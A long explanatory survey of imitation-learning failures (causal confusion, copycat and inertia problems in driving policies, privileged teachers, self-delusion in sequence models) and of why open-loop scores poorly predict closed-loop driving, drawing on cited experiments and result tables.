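de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem, in which a student relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action and does not cause it. Their example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives an image of both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when this light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well, but on the road it has no reason to start braking, because the light comes on only after the brake. An identical network with the dashboard masked out has to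 use the road, and learns to brake for pedestrians.

So more information produces worse driving. To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several standard tasks. It appeared as an extra number in simple control tasks and as a small symbol on the screen in Atari games. The comparison students received random noise instead of the number in the control tasks and unaltered images in the games. All students had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The comparison students approached the teacher's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while students with the extra cue needed many more demonstrations or failed altogether. In *Pong*, students with the extra cue had a lower held-out loss but scored worse in play.

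A driving experiment by Wang, Devin and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, shows the same pattern without an artificial cue. Two otherwise identical networks learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* from an overhead view, but one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
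| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Someone choosing by open-loop evaluation would have picked the network that crashed about twice as often. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.72 for the network given past positions, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

An imitator can also learn to rely on a wrong cue in its surroundings. Pomerleau's network that steered by the ditch beside a dirt road is a case of causal confusion, though the term came later. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why robots performed much worse after a mild change to the scene. The robots had learned to act on the surroundings as well as on the target object.

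### Changing one input at a time

In the brake-light example, we could settle the question by switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes. Researchers can test a trained student the same way.

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests, using about 5.5 million frames from a planning program. The policy received a camera image with depth, the goal, the drone's motion and the last velocity command. Its median error on held-out recordings was 0.02 meters per second, but it failed on all 60 missions when it flew the drone itself.

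Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from a different recorded frame. Swapping the last command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 meters per second and brought it close to the correct output for the other frame. Swapping the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01 meters per second. The policy was meant to fly between trees, yet on recordings the camera image had almost no effect on its output. The teacher's successive commands differed by only about 0.02 meters per second, so repeating the last command was enough to explain the excellent open-loop score.

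*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a related test on driving policies that receive several past frames. The test replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, which makes a moving car look stationary. A policy trained with ordinary behavior cloning then stopped in 41% of the cases where the car was moving and the policy had been about to continue, even with no red light or obstacle ahead.

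### Cars that stop and do not start again

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure in a policy that received only one image at a time, together with the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left". In recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary in the next frame. At ten frames a second, a minute at a red light gives 600 frames of waiting and only a few of moving off. The student can therefore learn to apply no throttle when its speed is zero, so it may never restart after stopping for a good reason. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

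The researchers studied inertia with NoCrash, a benchmark they built in the driving simulator CARLA. The policy has to follow 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A run succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a significant collision. The teacher was a program with full knowledge of the simulated world. The researchers counted a failure as inertia if the car had stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

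The share of runs that failed in this way rose with the amount of training data. Codevilla and colleagues compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving from a single town, and in most conditions 10 hours gave the best overall results. They explain that the extra hours mostly added more of the same ordinary driving, so the variety of situations grew too slowly. This explains a plateau better than a decline, but it shows why collecting more recordings, the usual remedy, may not help. The student also reacted better to other cars whose model and color were common in the data.

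Codevilla and colleagues' best policy completed 97% of runs in the training town when the roads were empty, but only 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it completed 90% on empty roads and 24% in dense traffic. Changing the town and weather lowered the success rate on empty roads by 7 percentage points, while adding dense traffic in the training town lowered it by 55.

Inertia explains little of that drop. In dense traffic under training conditions, 55 of this policy's 100 runs ended in collisions and only 3 ran out of time, according to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues, 2023). However, this policy already included a measure against inertia, described below.

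Chance also affected which failure occurred. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, and success in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained to recognize photographs reduced the variation from 23% to 4% in the empty town, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one collided more often, particularly with cars ahead, and the other tended to stop when there was no danger. A single training run is weak evidence about whether a method causes or fixes inertia.

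A car can also fail to restart because the network misreads the scene. Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their improved policy still appeared to show inertia at traffic lights. They took the part of the image that most influenced the decision to stop and searched the training data for the parts that the network represented most similarly. When the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light in 56% of cases and a pedestrian crossing in 18%. The network had probably misread the scene in those cases, so making it less dependent on the car's speed would not have helped.

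### Confounding or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. A confounder influences both a cue and an outcome, so they occur together even if neither causes the other, and it misleads a learner when it is hidden. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the student receives everything that the teacher's action depends on, so no confounder is hidden. Recordings of the teacher in a situation *s* therefore show the same distribution of actions as an experiment that puts the teacher in that situation: P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s). With unlimited recordings of every situation, behavior cloning would learn the right rule.

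Spencer and colleagues instead attribute the problem to covariate shift made worse by feedback. A student with limited data or a limited network has to make some errors, and training favors the errors that add least to the loss on the recordings. A student that copies the teacher's last action makes its errors at the rare moments when the teacher switches actions. The student's own actions then make those moments common.

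The evidence fits this account fairly well. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, some students with the extra cue caught up after many more demonstrations, as we would expect if they had lacked data. Codevilla and colleagues found that more data made inertia worse, but the extra hours came from the same town and the same driving program, so they probably added few of the missing situations. The causal account still helps us find the wrong cue, because an input swap works whichever explanation is right.

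The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy. De Haan and colleagues search for the inputs that really caused the teacher's actions. Spencer and colleagues ask how far the student's situations differ from the teacher's, and distinguish three regimes:

- **Easy.** The student can represent the teacher's policy exactly. Enough data and a large enough network drive the error to zero, and plain cloning works.
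- **Hard.** The student cannot represent the teacher's policy, and it reaches situations that the teacher never visits. The extra cost can grow as T²ε, where ε is the error rate, unless the teacher labels the student's situations.
- **Goldilocks.** The student cannot represent the teacher's policy, but the teacher visits every situation at least occasionally. If the student reaches no situation more than C times as often as the teacher does, cloning makes at most TCε errors.

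In the traffic light example, if the light turns green halfway through the 100 steps, the driver spends one step in the situation "green light, last action brake" and the copying student spends 50, so C is 50. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 × 50 × 0.01 = 50 errors, which equals the number of steps the student wastes at the green light.

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose weighting each recorded step by this ratio during training. The single step where the driver switches to the throttle would count 50 times as much, so a student that copied the previous action would no longer have a low training error. The method needs a simulator to see where the student goes, but no new answers from the teacher. If it can estimate the ratios accurately, the number of errors is at most about Tε. The ratios change as the student improves, so the program has to alternate between running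 the student and retraining it.

Spencer and colleagues could not show a benefit on the usual benchmarks because plain cloning already did well there. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, where the teacher scored 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, where the teacher scored 4,487. The result on Ant was less clear: cloning scored 3,353 to the teacher's 4,186, with a large spread between runs. They also repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results from cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. They conclude that these tasks belong to the easy regime and are too simple to reveal compounding errors.

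This is consistent with the poor scores that Wen and colleagues measured on tasks with the same names, because their students could not observe velocities. Spencer and colleagues agree that hiding information makes a benchmark harder, but warn that it can make the task impossible even for DAgger. They also accept that the causal explanation is correct when the teacher acts on something the student never observes, a problem that more data of the same kind cannot solve.

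### Taking the cue away

DAgger addresses copying directly, because its training data include the green lights where the student got stuck. The method of de Haan and colleagues also needs interaction. It trains one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, then finds the best subset by running the resulting policies or by asking the teacher about situations where those policies disagree. Offline fixes use only the original recordings, but Swamy and colleagues have proved that some copying problems cannot be solved without interaction.

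The simplest offline fix is to leave out the history. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies act only on the current observation, partly because adding past observations often makes them worse. But leaving out the history hurts performance when the task depends on motion or memory. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the HalfCheetah student scored 820 with two frames, despite copying, and −38 with one. Robot researchers are still looking for safe ways to add memory, and *Workspace Models* (2026) lists copycat behavior and causal confusion among the risks. *BPP* adds that long histories contain other irrelevant patterns, so hiding past actions does not remove every false cue.

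Removing one cue can also lead the student to another. When Lee withheld the last command from the drone policy, the policy copied the measured velocity instead and still completed no missions. One round of DAgger raised success to 21% of 180 missions, but the policy continued to copy its last command on the teacher's recordings. Lee then tried several remedies with two further rounds of data:

- Withholding the last command again led to copying the velocity.
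- Withholding both inputs stopped the copying but left a policy that fitted the teacher poorly, with a median error of 0.31 meters per second.
- Replacing both inputs with their average in half of the training frames reduced the dependence on velocity but not on the last command.
- Giving more weight to frames in which the command changed left both dependences in place.

None of these policies did better than the one from the first round. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little.

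### Predicting speed and reasons to stop

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained their network to predict the car's speed from the image. To do this, the image-processing part has to represent things that affect speed, such as free road, curves and traffic lights. The part that chooses actions can then use these features and depends less on the speed reading.

The second task raised success in dense traffic from 28% to 42% under training conditions and from 13% to 24% in a new town with new weather. Some cars still failed to restart. Cultrera and colleagues also criticize the method's high collision rate, which they suspect comes from overcorrecting the tendency to stand still.

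An alternative to speed prediction trains an early stage of the network to predict whether the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. A later stage uses this prediction to choose the steering, throttle and brake. Compared with a simpler network without the first stage, this method cut inertia failures from 17% of runs to 1% in the empty training town and from 16% to 6% in dense traffic. Its overall success rate in dense traffic was 50%, compared with 42% for speed prediction. The method needs recordings labelled with the reason the teacher stopped. A simulator can supply these labels automatically, but ordinary recordings of human driving do not contain them.

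Even 50% is far below the best result on NoCrash. In Cultrera and colleagues' comparison, a method trained with extra information, including overhead maps, completed 96% of the dense-traffic runs under training conditions and 66% in the new town with new weather. These results therefore do not establish a limit on what a camera-based driver can learn from a simulated teacher.

### Hiding the last action from the network

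Wen and colleagues tried to remove information about the previous action from the network's internal features. Their policy has an encoder, which turns the observations into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns these numbers into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the teacher's previous action from the encoder's output. Training adjusts the encoder so that the decoder can predict the teacher's current action but the adversary can't recover the previous one.

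A plain adversary removes too much information, because the previous action and the correct next action are usually similar, and erasing everything about one also erases much of the other. Wen and colleagues therefore use a target-conditioned adversary, which is also given the correct next action. Removing what the two actions share then no longer hinders the adversary, so the encoder only has to remove what is specific to the previous action. They also add noise to the encoder's output and penalize it for carrying more information than necessary.

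The full method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d. DAgger with 1,000 teacher queries did much better on Walker2d, reaching 2,170. On Humanoid, the full method raised the reward only from 565 to 671, while the teacher earned 4,963. The students' actions became harder to predict from their past actions on all six tasks, but on Hopper they remained much more predictable than the teacher's.

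On Hopper, adding the adversary alone raised the open-loop error on held-out demonstrations about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but more than doubled the reward. An engineer who picked the policy with the lower error would have picked the worse one.

The input from these robots was a short list of joint positions. With camera images, Wen and colleagues had not yet seen a significant improvement, and Chuang and colleagues found that the adversary could make performance worse. It reduced the HalfCheetah reward from 615 to 270. In dense NoCrash traffic, the agent trained with the adversary completed 31 of 100 runs, while plain cloning completed 34.

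### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues split the policy into two streams. The first receives the past and current frames and learns to predict the change in the teacher's action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The second receives the current frame and the first stream's internal features, and predicts the action itself. Knowing the last action helps a lot in predicting the next one but much less in predicting the change, so the first stream gains little from storing it. During training, the second stream's prediction errors do not update the first stream, because those updates could bring back the shortcut of copying the last action.

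In the CARLA recordings that Chuang and colleagues used, the action barely changed in 69% of steps, so copying the previous action was usually close to correct. They withheld the car's speed and tested several methods in dense NoCrash traffic. Cloning from a single frame completed 13 of 100 runs, cloning from several frames 34, DAgger 43 and the two-stream policy 52. When they replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, the two-stream policy stopped in 16% of cases and plain cloning in 41%.

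Splitting the policy into two streams may matter more than training it to predict the change in action. When Chuang and colleagues trained the history stream to predict the previous action instead, which should encourage copying, the policy still completed 47 runs, compared with 52 for the full method and 34 for plain cloning.

### Penalizing dependence on the last action

*Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) defines copying as harmful when the student's action depends on the teacher's previous action even after we know the teacher's current one. In the traffic-light recording, a student that watches the light presses the throttle at every step where the driver does. A copying student brakes at the first of these steps, where the driver's previous action was "brake", and presses the throttle at the rest. The driver's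 current action is the same at all these steps, but the copying student's action still changes with the driver's previous one, so its copying is harmful by this definition.

Seo and colleagues add a penalty for this dependence to the cloning loss:

loss = −(average log-probability of the teacher's actions) + α × (measured dependence).

They measure the dependence between the network's features and the previous action with a statistic computed directly from samples, which avoids the instability of training against an adversary. If the features satisfy the condition, so do the actions chosen from them. The weight α controls how much accuracy on the recordings they give up to reduce copying.

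The penalty raised scores in nine test settings, by widely varying amounts. With the teacher's level set at 100, the score rose from 53 to 80 on Walker2d with two frames and from 53 to 73 on a CARLA lane-following task, but hardly changed on Ant with four frames. The two-stream method of Chuang and colleagues did worse than plain cloning in all nine settings, and the adversary of Wen and colleagues did worse in four. These results show that a gain in one setting may not carry over to another. They do not show that the earlier gains were false, because Seo and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, on different data and with different networks.

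The penalty is also hard to tune from recordings alone. Raising α kept reducing the measured dependence, but the policy with the least dependence did not necessarily perform best. Seo and colleagues chose α by running the trained policies and comparing their scores, so the method needed rollouts even though it trained only on recordings. How to choose α without rollouts remains an open problem.

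## What happens when the teacher knew something the student cannot see?

Spencer and colleagues' account of copying assumes that the student receives everything the teacher acts on. Often it does not. A human driver may hear a siren that the car's cameras cannot record, and a teacher program in a simulator can read the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The student then has to predict actions whose reasons are missing from its inputs. If θ is the hidden factor, the best prediction from an observation *o* is the teacher's behavior averaged over θ:

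P(a | o) = Σ P(θ | o) P(a | θ, o), with the sum over all values of θ.

Suppose a pedestrian stands behind one parked van in 50, and the teacher, who can see the pedestrians, brakes only at those vans. A student that cannot see them but fits the recordings perfectly and samples its actions will brake at a random 2% of vans, whether or not anyone is there. If it always takes its most probable action, it will never brake. More recordings do not help, because the student has already learned the right average. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same average for language models that learn from a better-informed teacher.

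### An action mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem that appears over several steps, called self-delusion. Its smallest example has two closed boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The number of the prize box, θ, is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The teacher knows θ and always opens the prize box. The recordings include the teacher's choice and what was in the box, but not θ.

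A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, learns two facts from these recordings. The teacher opens each box half the time, and the opened box always contains the prize. Both are true of the teacher. If the teacher opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1.

When the model chooses, it has no information about θ, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. Its choice then enters the record as a teacher's choice would, so the model assigns probability 1 to winning the prize, although the true probability is ½.

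The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, written do(a). Nothing about the prize influenced this choice, so its probability is the same for both values of θ and cancels out of Bayes' rule:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½.

In the box game, the error lasts only until the box opens, but in longer tasks it can outweigh the evidence that should correct it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling game with five arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. Suppose the student pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This should divide the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is best by 0.75/0.25 = 3. But a student that treats its own pull as the teacher's also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds double, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from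 20% to 33%. The correct update omits the factor of 6 and lowers the probability to about 8%.

In one simulated run, a student of this kind pulled the same wrong arm on 19 of 20 turns, although only five of the 20 pulls paid out. Students that treated their own pulls as interventions tried several arms and mostly settled on the best one. The repetition looks like the copycat problem, but it persists even with unlimited data and a perfect fit to the recordings.

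Language models can make the same error when generating text. People who write about a research paper usually know who wrote it. A model that lacks this information may pick the name "Maxwell" at random, treat the name as evidence when it predicts the next words, and then repeat it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and tests the mechanism on a simpler task.

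### The padlock game

The task is to open a padlock by setting its 15 two-way switches to match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, while the last five change at random. The teachers know the whole code, so they flip only the switches that are wrong and open the lock within 15 moves. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on records of the starting positions, the flips and a final marker for success.

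The student can learn the first ten digits but has to guess the last five. In the recordings, a teacher who has flipped these switches has always opened the lock, so the student predicts that the lock will open after its own guesses, too. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, flipping each once tries only four of the eight possible combinations, yet the student puts the probability that the lock will open at nearly 100%.

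Douglas and colleagues measured self-delusion as the KL divergence between the student's prediction of success and the true probability, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. They then let the student play, marked each game as a success or failure by its actual result, and retrained the student on these games. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The retraining works because the student's flips do not depend on the hidden digits, so in the new data an action is no longer evidence about the code. The retraining requires games with a freshly randomized code and a true report of the result, but no teacher or access to the code.

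Retraining largely corrected the student's predictions about the lock but did not teach it to keep searching. The student found the right combination in 17.1% of games after retraining, compared with 16.3% before. A player who flips each unknown switch at most once, as the teachers do, tries at most six of the 32 combinations and so has at most a 19% chance of finding the right one. Trying all 32 would take 31 flips.

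### When interaction is enough

In the gambling game, a student can work out the best arm from the payouts if it interprets them correctly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study tasks of this kind, in which a hidden context *c* stays fixed during a run and the history gradually reveals it. A student trained only on recordings in effect calculates

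P(c | history) ∝ P(c) Π π_T(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c), with the product over past steps,

where sᵢ is the situation at step *i* and π_T is the teacher's policy. The correct formula for a student's own history leaves out the factor π_T, because the teacher did not choose those actions.

Swamy and colleagues compared the two formulas over 2,000 pulls in many versions of the five-arm game. The correct formula matched the teacher wherever the payouts carried any information. The other formula also worked in some versions, but a slight change to the game could make the student repeat its first arm forever, which was right in only one run in five.

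A less reliable teacher made the offline student more successful. If the teacher pulled the best arm only 30% of the time and each other arm 17.5%, the false factor in the earlier calculation would fall from 6 to about 1.7. A failure would then lower the odds of the chosen arm, as it should.

For long runs, Swamy and colleagues bound the gap between the teacher's and the student's average reward per step. When the student learns through interaction, the gap is at most the student's eventual error multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. Early errors, from before the student could know the context, have a negligible effect on the average over a long run. The offline bound adds up the errors from every step, including these unavoidable early ones.

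They conclude that interaction is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent compounding errors and the repetition that comes with them. It is sufficient if the history eventually reveals the context, the teacher could recover from the student's mistakes, and the student's network can represent a policy that uses the history. It is necessary only in the sense that offline training fails on some tasks, since the offline student succeeded in parts of the gambling experiment. A program can also provide the interaction without a teacher on call, which DAgger requires, by running the student in a simulator and adjusting it until its rollouts resemble the demonstrations.

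So when the teacher had hidden information, no offline fix for copying can be guaranteed to work in general. Hiding past actions from the student does not always work either, because a payout is useless to a student that cannot tell which arm produced it. An offline method may still work on a particular task, but we cannot tell from its held-out error. Swamy and colleagues saw this problem in a simulated running robot whose target speed only the teacher knew. The student received a signal of whether it was above or below the target. Adding the last five steps of history made a student trained by cloning perform worse, but caused no sharp decline in one trained with DAgger.

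### Teachers that can read the simulator

Driving researchers often create this mismatch on purpose. A program that reads the simulator's internal state can drive well without interpreting camera images, and it can produce unlimited demonstrations for a student that has only sensors. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the mismatch hurts the student in the CARLA driving simulator. The original teacher knew the exact position and motion of every road user, including those the student's sensors could not detect. It could brake for a pedestrian the student could not see, or pass close to a car because it knew exactly how fast that car was moving.

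Nguyen and colleagues restricted this teacher to information closer to the student's. It ignored road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view, braked for visible hazards nearby, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and left more room when turning across oncoming traffic. They trained the same student network on the same amount of data from the original and the restricted teacher. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.

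| Teacher | Routes of about 2 km: teacher / student | Routes of about 150 m: teacher / student |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the simulator | 73 / 22.5 | 97.0 / 83.6 |
| Restricted | 73 / 34.1 | 96.8 / 84.9 |

The two teachers drove equally well by this measure, but the restricted one produced a much better student on long routes. Student scores are averaged over three training runs, and the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. But the restricted teacher was also more cautious, so the comparison does not separate the effect of hidden information from that of safer driving. The student still scored less than half as much as its teacher on long routes, so other causes of failure remained.

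*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) isolated the effect of hidden information in smaller tasks. In one, an agent starts at the center of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a target in one of the four corners. Only the teacher sees which corner. A cloned student succeeded in 24% of runs, about as often as if it had picked one corner at random. When the student also saw the target, it succeeded every time.

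DAgger reached only 38% when the target was hidden. A student trained by reinforcement learning on the same restricted observations succeeded in every run, so the task was solvable. An agent that cannot see the target has to visit one corner after another, but the informed teacher always goes straight to the right one. Its labels therefore never show how to search, no matter how many of the student's situations it labels. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that the history will reveal the context whichever policy is acting. These students also had no memory beyond their previous action.

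Even when no search is needed, the value of an informed teacher depends on how predictable the world is. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared DAgger with reinforcement learning on simulated walking robots. Copying the teacher became less competitive as they added random noise to the motors. When motion is predictable, the student can largely infer the robot's current state from a few recent observations, but random disturbances keep creating new uncertainty for the student that the teacher does not share.

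### Changing what the teacher knows

If the student cannot receive the missing information, the designer can remove it from the teacher. Mammadov and colleagues train the teacher on an internal representation that keeps only what both agents can observe. In the corner task, a separate network predicted the target from the teacher's representation only 25.4% of the time, which is about chance. This teacher had to learn to search, and its student then succeeded in every run.

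Sometimes the teacher relies on a distinction that does not matter. A robot that inserts a symmetric peg can hold it in any of eight equivalent orientations, which a camera cannot tell apart. A student whose teacher knew the peg's exact pose succeeded about 55% of the time. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a teacher that instead receives a 3D point cloud and earns its reward for inserting the peg in any of the eight orientations. Its student succeeded 98% of the time. The project also switched from cloning to DAgger, so the new teacher may not account for the whole gain.

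Human teachers can work with less information too. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) hid the shape of the hole from people operating a peg-insertion robot by video, and showed maze-game players only their immediate surroundings. The demonstrators had to explore, while the recordings kept the full images for the student. Students trained on these demonstrations did better on unseen tasks than students of fully informed demonstrators. In the paper's theory, one part of the error grows with √(I/m), where *I* is the amount of task information the demonstrator uses and *m* is the number of tasks demonstrated. Hiding information can also worsen the demonstrator's own performance, which adds a separate term to the error.

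Language model developers face the same choice when they give the teaching model a reference solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) explains that a teacher that already has the answer stops hesitating, so the student gets no example of the deliberation it needs. In an experiment in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), a student improved under a stronger teacher whether or not the teacher had the solution, but its reasoning was shorter and its score lower when the teacher had it. *DAPD* (2026) describes a comparison that gave both sides the same information, which reduced the student's overconfidence and preserved its performance. With images, the student may not learn when to look closer. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) reports that a student used its own tools less when its teacher received a ready-made close-up.

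### When hidden information does no harm

A teacher can safely know more than the student if the extra knowledge does not change its actions. Mammadov and colleagues express this as a condition on the teacher's observation o_T and the student's observation o_S:

P(a | o_T, o_S) = P(a | o_S).

When the student's observations reveal the hidden factor, an action carries no further evidence about it, so conditioning on the action and intervening to choose it give the same prediction. In the box game, if the prize box had a visible mark, the student could learn to open the marked box. Ortega and colleagues conclude that self-delusion disappears when no hidden factor affects the teacher's actions, and that it should be negligible when the observations almost reveal the hidden factor. The copycat problem can still occur in these cases if data are limited.

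*Morphometric Imitation* (2026) gives an example with a robot hand. The teacher received each object's physical properties, while the student had to infer their effects from 3D points and its joint sensors. In simulation, the student succeeded in 93.8% of attempts overall, compared with 91.8% for the teacher. With a cube, however, the student succeeded in 76.6% of attempts, compared with 92.1% for the teacher.

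## Why can a driving model match recorded drivers and still drive badly?

Drift, copying and hidden information can all leave an imitator's open-loop score almost unchanged. Researchers can test how well that score still predicts performance by training many agents, evaluating each one in both open loop and closed loop, and comparing the results. They have done this most thoroughly for driving, where recordings are plentiful and crashes in a simulator hurt no one.

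### Forty-five steering networks

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in depth, training loss, camera set-up and amount of training data (12 minutes to 80 hours). The teacher program controlled the throttle and brake, so the experiment tested only steering.

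The researchers saved each network at several points in training and scored each saved version in two ways. The open-loop score was the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the teacher's on recordings. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips the network completed in a new town with new weather. They discarded the half of the networks with the worst open-loop scores and calculated the correlation between the two scores for the rest. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means that either score predicts the other perfectly.

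| Open-loop measure | Recordings | Strength of correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Forward camera, with noise added to the teacher's steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Forward and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong direction (left, straight or right) | Forward camera | 0.65 |
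| Share of frames where the error exceeds a set fraction of the teacher's angle | Forward camera | 0.64 |

The usual measure's correlation with success is 0.39, so it accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success (0.39² ≈ 0.15). Side cameras improved the evaluation most. They pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images tested whether the network could steer back after turning away from its path. NVIDIA had used side cameras to train its network.

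The last two measures in the table ignore small differences that are unlikely to matter. For example, a one-degree error is serious on a straight road, where the correct angle is near zero, but much less so in a sharp turn.

Codevilla and López's group also tested whether an engineer could use these scores to choose a network. They varied six design choices, one at a time, and checked in two towns whether the network with the best open-loop score also drove best. It did in 6 of 12 cases when the score was mean squared error, and in 10 when it was the relative measure in the table's last row. In one case, training on absolute error instead of squared error raised the mean squared error in the training town from 0.0010 to 0.0012 but also raised the success rate from 84% to 96%.

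### Steady bias and random error

Two of the networks had similar average errors on the recordings, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, such a mistake causes only a brief spike in the error, which hardly affects the average.

An average also doesn't show whether errors cancel out. Suppose a car makes ten steering decisions a second and nothing corrects its course. One network's errors move the car 2 centimeters to the right with each decision. After 100 decisions, or ten seconds, the car is 2 meters off course and probably out of its lane. Another network's errors move the car 10 centimeters with each decision, but left or right at random. These errors mostly cancel, so after 100 decisions the car is typically about 10 × √100 = 100 centimeters off course.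 The second network's mean squared error is 25 times as high, but its car has drifted half as far. After 400 decisions, the first car is 8 meters off course and the second is typically about 2 meters off.

This example leaves out changes in the car's heading, but it shows why a small steady bias can cause a crash when larger random errors do not. Codevilla and colleagues used this idea to build a measure that multiplied each error by the car's speed and added up the results over several successive frames, so that errors to the left and right could cancel. To their surprise, it predicted success no better than ordinary absolute error. One possible reason is that the sum still comes from recordings, which stay the same however the network steers.

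### Planning a path without seeing the road

Many newer driving models are planners, which output, rather than a steering angle, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Researchers commonly tested them on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. The main score was displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. A second score, the collision rate, measured how often the plans would have hit a recorded obstacle.

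*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that received no camera or laser data, only information about the car's own motion, including its past path. Its displacement error was about 20% lower than that of planners that observed the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the past path, because other planners did not receive it, and compared the resulting network, Ego-MLP, with UniAD and VAD, two elaborate vision-based planners. Ego-MLP used only the car's velocity, acceleration and heading angle, and a command such as "turn left".

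| Planner | Displacement error | Collision rate | Road-edge collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, without it | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, without it | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Going straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

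A network that could not see the road matched the vision systems on the two usual scores. About 74% of nuScenes is straight-ahead driving, where the car's current motion nearly determines its position three seconds later. That motion also reflects the human driver's reaction to the road. A driver who is slowing down usually has a reason, so a planner can predict further slowing without detecting the reason. This is the same kind of shortcut as in the copycat problem, and it also fails once the planner drives.

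Li and colleagues confirmed that VAD relied on this shortcut by changing one input at a time. When they replaced all its camera images with blanks, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. Halving its speed reading while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 meters.

The last column of the table shows the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, a measure Li and colleagues added. Ego-MLP did worse on it than both vision systems. But this measure can mislead too. Setting VAD's speed reading to zero lowered its road-edge rate from 2.47% to 1.23%, because a car that plans to stay still seldom reaches the edge. Conversely, UniAD's optional last step, which moves its plans away from other road users, lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

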